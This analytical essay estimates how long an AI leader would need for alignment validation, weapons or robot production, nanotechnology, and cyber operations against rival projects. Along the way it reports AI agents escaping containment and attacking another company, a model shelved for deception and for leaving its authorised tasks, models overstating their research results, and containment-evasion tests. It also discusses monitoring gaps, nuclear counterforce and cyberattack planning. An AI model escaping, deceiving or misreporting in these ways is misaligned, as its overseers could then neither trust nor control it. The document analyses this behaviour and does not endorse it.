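OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 gives some idea of how long one round of alignment and validation takes. After its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, the company stopped part of its training to tighten security and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that this included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) The largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, a modest overhead if it works.

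The same post says that on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It took the company 25 days to establish what the model could do, which is easier than establishing what it would do if it had the chance.

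The agent's escape onto the internet on 20 September led to another pause. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause to 20 September through 1 October. But OpenAI did not resume the training run in which the escape happened. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the company chose to start a new run with more alignment training, even though the old one already penalised such escapes.

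The case closest to a full round is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

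| What happened at OpenAI | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Pause from 20 September, to close a gap in containment | 11 days |
| Pause reported in August, to improve security and monitoring | 2 weeks |
| Confirming that Astra had Critical cyber capability | 25 days |
| From the report that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved to GPT-6.2's release | 5 to 9 weeks |

The two pauses mostly measure how fast OpenAI can repair its containment. The last interval is better evidence about alignment, but only a rough guide. OpenAI must have known about the failed tests before the press did, and it may already have been training the successor. GPT-6.2 also only had to be good enough for customers, and OpenAI can protect them by withdrawing the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of similar length, at least six weeks, before pretraining the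 company's next model.

Validation is further behind than these short delays suggest. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Evidence withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

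METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to a system for a decisive act, because such a system could by definition cause a catastrophe. The leader would have to rely on evidence about alignment, which METR found inadequate even for models that pose little danger. METR published its verdict about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied, though reviewers who work inside the company could be quicker. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, with METR and three other organisations.

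### How far AI labour would shorten the work

By the time a developer has a system capable of a decisive act, it will also have a huge supply of AI researchers. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which they fit 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. At that rate, even a three-month delay would allow about 25 years of research. One of the two forecasters who extended Karnofsky's scenario estimated that, if the system was misaligned to begin with, Magma would have a 50% to 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe with useful AI assistants and a 10% chance without them.

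AI already does a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If progress continues at roughly this pace, a leader will soon be able to hand AI most of the coding and routine experiments in alignment research.

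Agents do worse at finding new ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task. These results will soon be out of date, and the leader's system would by assumption be far more capable.

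The more lasting problem may be that the first two models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could catch this because it could measure how well the new method trained a model. Other work is just as easy to check. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify a mathematical proof, and an attack on a security barrier either succeeds or fails. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment in the autumn, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. No comparable test can show that a model will behave well when it first has real power. People have to judge the evidence, and if AI produced most of it, they also have to judge whether the AI is honest.

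The leader has to validate its AI assistants before it can rely on them to save time validating anything else, although it can do this with weaker models before the lead time starts. Anthropic warns that misaligned AI researchers could sabotage alignment work without anyone noticing, and that developers who cannot trust them lose most of their benefit. *What's the short timeline plan?* therefore sets a minimum requirement that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially is not successfully scheming against its developers.

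Training runs also take time, no matter how many researchers are available. Suppose a round of auditing and retraining takes eight weeks: three for diagnosis, coding and small experiments, three for training, and two for people to judge the results. AI that does the first part ten times faster would shorten the round to 5.3 weeks, and even infinitely fast AI would shorten it only to five. More computing power or better algorithms might shorten the training run, but the leader can speed up the human part only by letting people check less.

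### Low, middle and high estimates

The total is the time for any redesign, plus the rounds of auditing and retraining, plus a final validation of the finished system for the act itself.

| Estimate | Redesign | Rounds | Months per round | Final validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | none | 2 | 1 | 1 month | 3 months |
| Middle | none | 4 | 2 | 4 months | 12 months |
| High | 12 months | 6 | 2 | 12 months | 36 months |

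In the low case, ordinary training nearly works and the leader has done most of the alignment research on earlier models. The task is narrow, and people can check the system's plan before it acts. A month per round is slightly faster than OpenAI's replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra, but better AI labour makes that pace plausible. The final month leaves time for little more than a review by people who already know the system well, so the leader would accept a risk that outside reviewers probably would not.

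The middle case also assumes that the basic design is sound. Two months per round is near the top of the range for GPT-6.1's replacement, because the leader holds this system to a higher standard than it would a product. Four rounds is a guess, in line with Bowman's expectation of a small number. The final validation allows three months for an outside review, about as long as METR's verdict took to appear, and one month to deal with the objections. If AI labour cut each round from two months to five weeks, as in the example above, the total would fall to about nine months.

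In the high case, the developer makes one of the discoveries on Soares's list and has to rebuild the system and train it again from the start. Epoch AI allows three months for a single large training run, so a year for the rebuilding and retraining seems reasonable. Six rounds of corrections follow. A model that passes its audits only on the sixth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the second, so the developer spends another year looking for a different kind of evidence.

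The work could take longer than three years. If aligning such a system takes a scientific advance that neither people nor their AI assistants can produce in time, the leader will reach the end of its lead with a system it cannot trust, and will have to use it anyway or abandon the act.

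## How long would it take to build the physical means?

Making enough new missiles or robots to be decisive would probably take three to four years, even with a very capable AI system in charge. That is several times longer than the leads measured so far, and longer than the year that alignment and validation might take. Only a new way of manufacturing, such as molecular nanotechnology, could shorten this stage to months, and nobody knows whether that would work.

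Software alone, or a state's existing weapons, may not be enough against a rival protected by a nuclear-armed government, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leader would then need a defence against those weapons, or enough industrial superiority to make the other side give in.

### More of the weapons that exist

The least ambitious plan is to make more missiles and interceptors (missiles that shoot down other missiles). The designs are already finished, so the remaining steps are to find the money, sign a contract, make and assemble the parts, and deliver the weapons.

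The United States has had to go through these steps since its 2026 war with Iran ran down its missile stocks. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the total time for an order of JASSM air-launched cruise missiles at 53 months. The contract takes six months, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the order takes another 11 months. For ship-launched interceptors, the first delivery comes 36 to 39 months after funding. Any one order has to go through the steps in sequence, and CSIS says the problem now is time rather than money.

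Part of that time is queueing, which a determined government could cut. CSIS notes that lead times lengthen when orders exceed a contractor's capacity or when the contractor fills allies' orders in between. Existing factories could raise output of the latest Patriot interceptors from about 650 a year to 2,000 by adding shifts and workers. AI could also draft and negotiate contracts in days. Building new capacity takes longer. The manufacturer has agreed to raise output of THAAD, another interceptor, from 96 a year to 400, but Navy Times' *Race of attrition* (2026) reports that the similar agreement for Patriot spreads the increase over seven years.

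The starting stock is also low. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimates that the Pentagon has less than 10% of the main interceptors it would need for a long war with China, as Defense One (2026) reported. In the first four days of the Iran war, American and allied forces fired about 1,738 of these and similar missiles at 622 incoming ones, nearly three for each.

Governments have expanded arms production faster than this in emergencies. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares several cases. American fighter output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing industry, took four years to scale up despite enormous government spending. Small drones are the main exception, because Ukrainian makers could start in workshops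 without building factories first.

A new weapon adds years of design and testing. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

### Cheap interceptors and nuclear deterrence

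Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main protection for this ability. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would reverse. A state could then afford to build a missile shield, find and destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces, and shoot down whatever survived.

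These prices are illustrative, and the example depends on a hundredfold fall in cost. Elsewhere in the article, Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. If stopping each missile still took nearly three interceptors, as in the Iran war, the defender would spend almost three times as much as the attacker.

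Even a tenfold fall in costs is ambitious. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies and found that research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31% to 51%, so their costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale argues that costs could fall further because suppliers' prices also include a lot of research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

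In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to break out in this way once it had a sufficient AI lead. The missile shield would include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. To build that many in five years, the state would have to make 20,000 a year, ten times the maximum production rate for Patriot interceptors, and it would also have to launch them. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target.

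Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that any of this would give an attacker enough confidence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they point out that missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of sea, where the water blocks radar and ocean noise drowns out quiet vessels. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but even a defender with weaker AI than the attacker's can jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and hide missile trucks under netting or among dummies.

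The attacker also has to find everything at once. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the chance for each submarine is 99%, the chance of destroying all ten is 90%. A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, the attacker would need to fire about ten at each warhead, or 2,000 in all, for a 90% chance of stopping every one. Pimpale's orbital shield has to be far larger than that because only a small share of the satellites would be in range at any moment.

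Nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would risk his country on it. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces would still have to test equipment, rewrite doctrine and practise, however fast the technology arrived.

Both sides agree that speed matters. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be a dangerous period if AI improved faster than other states adapted, particularly if it got better at analysing data that the leader already collects, since nobody outside would notice. Replacing submarines or warheads would take the defender a decade, but decoys and netting might take weeks. Pimpale's two to five years therefore looks more like a minimum than a central estimate, at least against Russia or China.

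### A robot-run industrial base

A leader might instead try to expand its whole industry. AI can manage factories better, but they still need human workers, whose number is limited. Robots capable of most manual work would remove that limit, because they could build factories that make more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, call this expansion an industrial explosion. They divide it into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then automated factories reproduce themselves without human help, and finally manufacturers learn to build with atomic precision.

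The leader needs software that can control the robots, factories to make them and a supply of components. It can work on all three at the same time, and finished software can be copied to every robot almost at once. The growth that follows has to happen in sequence, because each generation of robots must be built before it can build the next.

Robot output is still small. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 industrial arms in 2025. In the first half of 2026, humanoid shipments reached about 19,100 according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), or more than 22,000 according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Because Chinese makers account for more than 97% of shipments by TechNode's count,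 an American leader would have to build up an industry that is now almost entirely in its main rival's country.

Most humanoid robot components are plentiful. The scarcest is the precision reducer, a gear that lowers a motor's speed to increase its force at a robot's joints. The world makes enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think makers could increase this output ten- to thirtyfold in an emergency. They estimate that the world could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year three years after demand took off. They assume people run the expansion, so a superintelligent manager might increase production faster.

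New buildings are a larger obstacle, and construction times depend heavily on the country:

| Facility | Time to build |
|---|---|
| Robot or car factory, China | 6 to 9 months at best |
| Existing car plant, converted, United States | 6 to 10 months |
| Robot or car factory, most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Very large AI data centre | just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| Chip factory, Taiwan | about 20 months |
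| Chip factory, Europe | 34 months |
| Chip factory, United States | 38 months |

The factory times come from Denain and Rivière, and the range for data centres comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Semiconductor Digest reported the chip factory times, which include design and permits, from an industry conference talk by an executive at Exyte, a company that builds such plants. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives averages for the 2010s of 918 days in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. AI could speed up the paperwork, and a government could waive much of it, so the Taiwanese figure is probably a better guide to construction time in an emergency than the American one.

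### How fast could it double?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. It estimates that if robots and AI did all the work using 2017 production methods, and the economy reinvested everything it made, its physical output could double about once a year.

Today's economy could not start growing at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change industry by industry. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand, and its output would take 2.4 years to double if every plant ran around the clock and new ones took no time to build. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second roughly two more. With long delays and low investment, the first could take almost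 seven years.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months if builders left out offices and other things that only human workers need, built cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brought back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Going much lower is hard because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip factories need time to raise the share of chips that work.

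A simple equation from the same analysis shows how much such delays matter. Let a be the amount of new capital that one unit of capital produces in a year, and L the delay in years before new capital starts working. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

If a is 2 and there is no delay, capital doubles every 4.2 months. A six-month delay lengthens this to 7.3 months. If better engineering made capital ten times as productive, capital would double every 12 or 13 days without the delay, but would still take 2.4 months with it.

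Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings, which would require new factories to start work within days. One way to achieve this is to make everything smaller. An engineer commenting on Binder's analysis argues that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and calculates a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop. The engineer says that ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

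For a worked example, suppose that the leader controls 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than the world is likely to have made by the end of 2026. It needs eight months to build the first new factories, after which the number of robots doubles every T months. The time to reach a target is

8 + T × log₂(target ÷ 100,000).

To reach ten million robots, the leader has to multiply its stock by 100, which takes 6.6 doublings. At six months each, that is 40 months, or 48 with the initial delay.

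| Doubling time | Months to 1 million robots | Months to 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48 | 88 |
| 6 months | 28 | 48 |
| 4 months | 21 | 35 |
| 1 month | 11 | 15 |

The 48-month result agrees with Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. The bottom row shows that when doublings are very fast, building the first factories takes most of the time.

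The robots would also need AI processors. Binder uses an estimate that a server with eight current processors does as much computing as 30 human brains, so ten million robots working around the clock would need about 2.7 million processors. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), puts the number of AI processors in the United States at more than five million. If that is right, existing chips could run the first ten million robots, but one more doubling would use up the entire US supply. Readers of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* disagree with him about whether chips would hold growth back. On these numbers, chips would not delay the start of growth but could slow it within a few years, although estimates of a brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

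### Winning through growth

An actor with a fast-growing industrial base might not need to attack anyone. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how economic feedback could keep widening the gap between a leader and a follower until the follower can no longer catch up. The leader's better AI is used more widely, so the leader learns more about how to improve it and earns more money for hardware.

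Sytsma models two competing economies and runs the model with thousands of different assumptions. The outcomes fall into two groups. Either imitation and slow investment erode the lead, or the feedback is strong enough to turn even a modest lead into extreme dominance. AI that rapidly improves itself can produce dominance, but wide use and reinvestment can also produce it without rapid self-improvement. The follower does much better if it intervenes while the gap is small.

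A head start gives little advantage in output if both sides grow at the same rate. With a lead of L months and a doubling time of T months, the leader's output is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. In Binder's example, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year gives four times the production. A seven-month lead gives only 1.5 times, or 3.4 times if output doubles every four months. This ratio stays constant while the growth rates are equal, so Sytsma's feedback can increase it only by making the leader grow faster.

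Growth is also a poor substitute for a decisive act, because the rival may finish its own dangerous AI system while the leader's economy is still outgrowing the rival's. Economic dominance might later let the leader buy out or coerce the rival, but by then that system could have caused a catastrophe. Sytsma assumes that both sides can deploy advanced AI reliably and never lose control of it, so the model omits this danger.

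### Nanotechnology and the case for skipping the bottlenecks

Molecular nanotechnology would build products by putting individual molecules in place. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and set out designs for molecular machines and factories in *Nanosystems* (1992). In Yudkowsky's version in *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligent system designs proteins, a laboratory makes them, and they assemble themselves into a crude first factory, which builds a better one. Nobody has built such a factory, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in a published debate with Drexler in 2003 that chemical reactions do not allow the control it would need.

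The steps are to design the first machine, make its parts, test whether they work together, correct the design, let the machine copy itself, and have the copies build and test the device the act requires. A laboratory can try many designs at once, but it can't make each correction until it has the previous result.

If machines could copy themselves, the copying might be quick compared with the other steps. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. Growing from one milligram to a thousand tonnes takes 40 doublings, so machines that multiplied as fast would need between 40 days and four months. If they also grew from common materials, as living things do, they would depend much less on worldwide supply chains.

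The best argument that a superintelligent designer could skip the usual delays is that people run so many experiments because they are bad at predicting the results. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory show that a forecaster in the 2010s would have badly underestimated AI's effect on prediction. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, researchers would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s. Another AI system proposed nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. A much better designer might need only a few experiments, and it might find a route that uses no large factories. The construction times above would then be irrelevant, since they apply only to known ways of making things. Molecular machines in living cells already build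 complicated structures and copy themselves, so physics does not rule out such a route.

But these successes were all in prediction, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable data exist for molecular factories. The new compounds came from calculations, and chemists still have to work out how to make most of them. Pimpale points out that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, say that better predictions from a wrong theory could keep scientists attached to it longer.

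The main uncertainty is therefore how many experiments a superintelligence would need. It would probably need far fewer than people do, but there is no evidence that it could manage with almost none. Its operators would also have to trust a self-copying machine whose design they might not understand. Testing the machine thoroughly would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

### Low, middle and high estimates

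All the times below run from the start of the lead time.

| Means | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New missiles and interceptors of existing types | 12 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| Robot-run industrial base | 21 months | 48 months | 88 months |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 3 months | 54 months | never |

For missiles, the low figure assumes that AI and emergency powers remove contract delays, and that the leader can convert a factory in about the time it takes to convert a car plant and deliver soon afterwards. The middle figure is a typical lead time from CSIS, and the high figure is the seven years planned for the Patriot expansion. A state could also order missiles years before the lead time starts. A shield against a major nuclear power belongs near the high end, if it is possible at all.

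The robot figures come from the worked example. The low estimate is for one million robots that double every four months, and the other two are for ten million that double every six or twelve months. The figures do not include the time the robots would need to make weapons or anything else.

For nanotechnology, the low estimate allows four two-week rounds of experiments and 40 days of copying. The middle estimate allows 50 one-month rounds and four months of copying. The number of rounds is a guess, and no existing project provides a basis for a better one. The high estimate covers the possibility that Smalley was right, or that the work needs a discovery that even a superintelligent system cannot make in time to matter.

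## Could a cyber operation stop rival projects faster?

The leader could probably prepare a cyber operation against rival AI projects in about six months, whereas new missiles or robots would take three or four years. But it would probably set the rivals back only about two months. They would keep their staff, most of their hardware and very likely a copy of their models, and could start again once they had cleaned up their networks.

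Software is attractive because it needs no factories and costs almost nothing to copy. Some people in the debate over pivotal acts have imagined an AI that spends a month finding a few flaws in widely used programs and turns them into something like Stuxnet. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It is still the standard example of software destroying machinery, but it took years to prepare.

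### Stuxnet

The plan dates from 2006, when President George W. Bush was complaining that his only choices were to let Iran get the bomb or go to war to stop it. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) quotes the journalist David Sanger's account, in which one aim was to cripple Iran's nuclear progress "at least for a while". *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) cites forensic evidence that the operation took five years to develop.

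Learning about the target was a large part of the work. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says the two countries mapped the enrichment plant at Natanz, built a replica using centrifuges that had belonged to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, and tested their code on it repeatedly. They also needed a person on site. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) says a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped collect the intelligence they used to update and install the worm.

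Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. According to Dawn, the plant had 9,000 at the time. Their 2011 follow-up report, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and slowed the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The loss still mattered because Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all.

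Estimates of the total delay differ widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises the opposite view of Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London, who argued that the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that Iran had installed more centrifuges since the worm was discovered. The officials were presumably comparing Iran's progress with what it would have achieved without the attack, which nobody can observe. Inspectors could measure the uranium stock, and it suggests a delay of months at most.

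### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer thinks Stuxnet's slowness was typical. Hackers work through systems that other people designed and control, and they have to stay hidden, because a victim who notices them can delete their code and fix the flaw they used. He argues that they therefore face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly they produce an effect after starting work. Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is how much power they have over the target system and what happens to it.

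Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target and make more mistakes. Spreading to more systems makes it more likely that a victim will raise the alarm. Precise effects require longer preparation and usually fewer targets. A decisive act would need speed, reach and precision at once, because it has to fit within the lead, disable every rival and spare everybody else.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine by hackers with Russian backing.

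| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Systems down for up to 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Permanent loss of data, in Ukraine and abroad |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption, with its spread under control |

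The election commission recovered from backups that the hackers had overlooked, and the power companies switched to manual control. The 2016 operation could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but the hackers made a basic error. Only NotPetya measurably hurt Ukraine's economy, and its makers lost control of it. It spread around the world, did billions of dollars of damage and hit Russian organisations too. A leader in AI would run a similar risk if it attacked software that its own data centres also use.

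Five operations by one country against one victim are weak evidence for a general law. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's assessment leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. Few goals could be more important or urgent than those of a decisive act. A critic of US Cyber Command, writing in War on the Rocks, says operations that could help within hours take weeks or months because the command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If that is right, a new organisation with thousands of AI agents could be much faster.

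Smeets thinks the difficulty of a cyber operation depends on how precise it has to be. Anybody with a hammer can steal a handbag from a parked car on a quiet street, but taking a particular handbag from a particular moving car at two o'clock requires planning, intelligence and probably a team. The leader would have to do the equivalent to dozens of cars at once. Smeets does not give a typical preparation time, but ALSSA, a US military publisher of doctrine, puts it at weeks, months or years.

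Much of this work can be done in advance, as the 2026 war with Iran showed. Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that Iran had experienced hackers and little reason to hold back against Israel, since the two were already exchanging missiles. Yet Iran's cyber operations achieved little at first because it had to do much of the groundwork after the war began, when its enemy was already alert. The United States and Israel had spent years gaining access to Iranian networks and reportedly used cameras and communications systems to locate targets. A state planning a decisive act could likewise begin this work before its lead time starts.

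### What AI speeds up

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its strong security.

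AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether the model could also carry out a long attack. The test was a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, and AISI reported that it also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Those conditions are less reassuring than they were in the spring, because OpenAI's Astra has since reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which covers well-protected systems too.

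Anthropic did not stay ahead for long. At the end of April, just over three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, two successes are practically the same result as three. The lead lasted about two months if it began on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had a version of the model. According to The Decoder, AISI sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Any developer that reaches the same general level should therefore acquire them, even without trying to.

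Governments expected the ability to spread further. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop took this to mean that the public would have broad access to such models within the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese models were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

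AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity fits that warning. So a leader would have a month or two before its nearest American competitor matched its ability, and perhaps half a year before most Chinese developers did. If the leader took six months to prepare an attack, its rivals might by then be searching their own networks with an AI as good as the one that planned it.

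AI can also reduce the time needed to learn about a target. Smeets considers people the most important part of a cyber force, including linguists, analysts and testers as well as hackers. AI could supply most of these skills in quantity. Smeets worries that criminals already use AI to make sense of gigabytes of stolen documents in languages they cannot read.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid gives an idea of how much time AI could save. The hackers took five months from first contact with the companies to reach the control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. If AI had made the learning ten times faster, the whole operation would have taken 6.4 months instead of 19. If it had also halved the time to get in, the total would have been 3.9 months.

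### What still takes time

AI has become much better at finding unknown flaws, but finding them was seldom what held hackers back. Smeets calls such flaws perhaps the least important component of a military cyber force, because most operations use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Attackers mainly need to know the network better than its owners do. Smeets quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, who said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without unknown flaws.

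Some of that knowledge is out of reach. Tuncdogan explains that the most valuable systems may have no outside connection, so only an insider or a human agent can get to them. Attackers also sometimes have to wait until the target installs a new component that happens to contain a flaw, and even a million AI agents would not shorten that wait. If defenders detect the attack partway through, they may take the machine offline, and the attackers would lose much of their progress.

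Isolation is far from perfect. OpenAI's agent found a way onto the internet in September, so a capable attacker might be able to break into an isolated system. But OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent within minutes, and a rival that expected an attack would presumably watch just as closely.

Testing is another obstacle. The makers of Stuxnet could build a replica to test it on because they knew which machines Iran had. An AI developer's training cluster runs on software that the company partly writes itself and constantly changes. A leader could simulate the cluster only as well as its intelligence about it allowed, and would need to build a new simulation for each rival.

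Software flaws that the leader could exploit also get fixed while it prepares. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a dozen large organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software, and the flaws Anthropic described in public already had fixes. According to Smeets, suppliers take an average of about a month to fix moderately severe flaws in web applications and 150 days for industrial control systems. Customers then need more time to install the fixes. A leader that found exploitable flaws on the first day and then spent a year aligning its system would have to find replacements for many of them.

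Using a flaw usually reveals it. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons because their ability to do harm is temporary. He compares hackers to magicians, who need a new trick once the audience has seen how the old one works. Iranian engineers at first took the centrifuge failures caused by Stuxnet for accidents, and some lost their jobs over them. If centrifuges broke in the same way today, Iran would suspect a cyberattack at once.

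### Why AI projects are hard to stop

Natanz was a single plant full of machines that Iran could barely replace. An AI project is spread over many data centres. Its most valuable product is a file of model weights, and the developer can keep copies in several places, including on offline disks in a safe.

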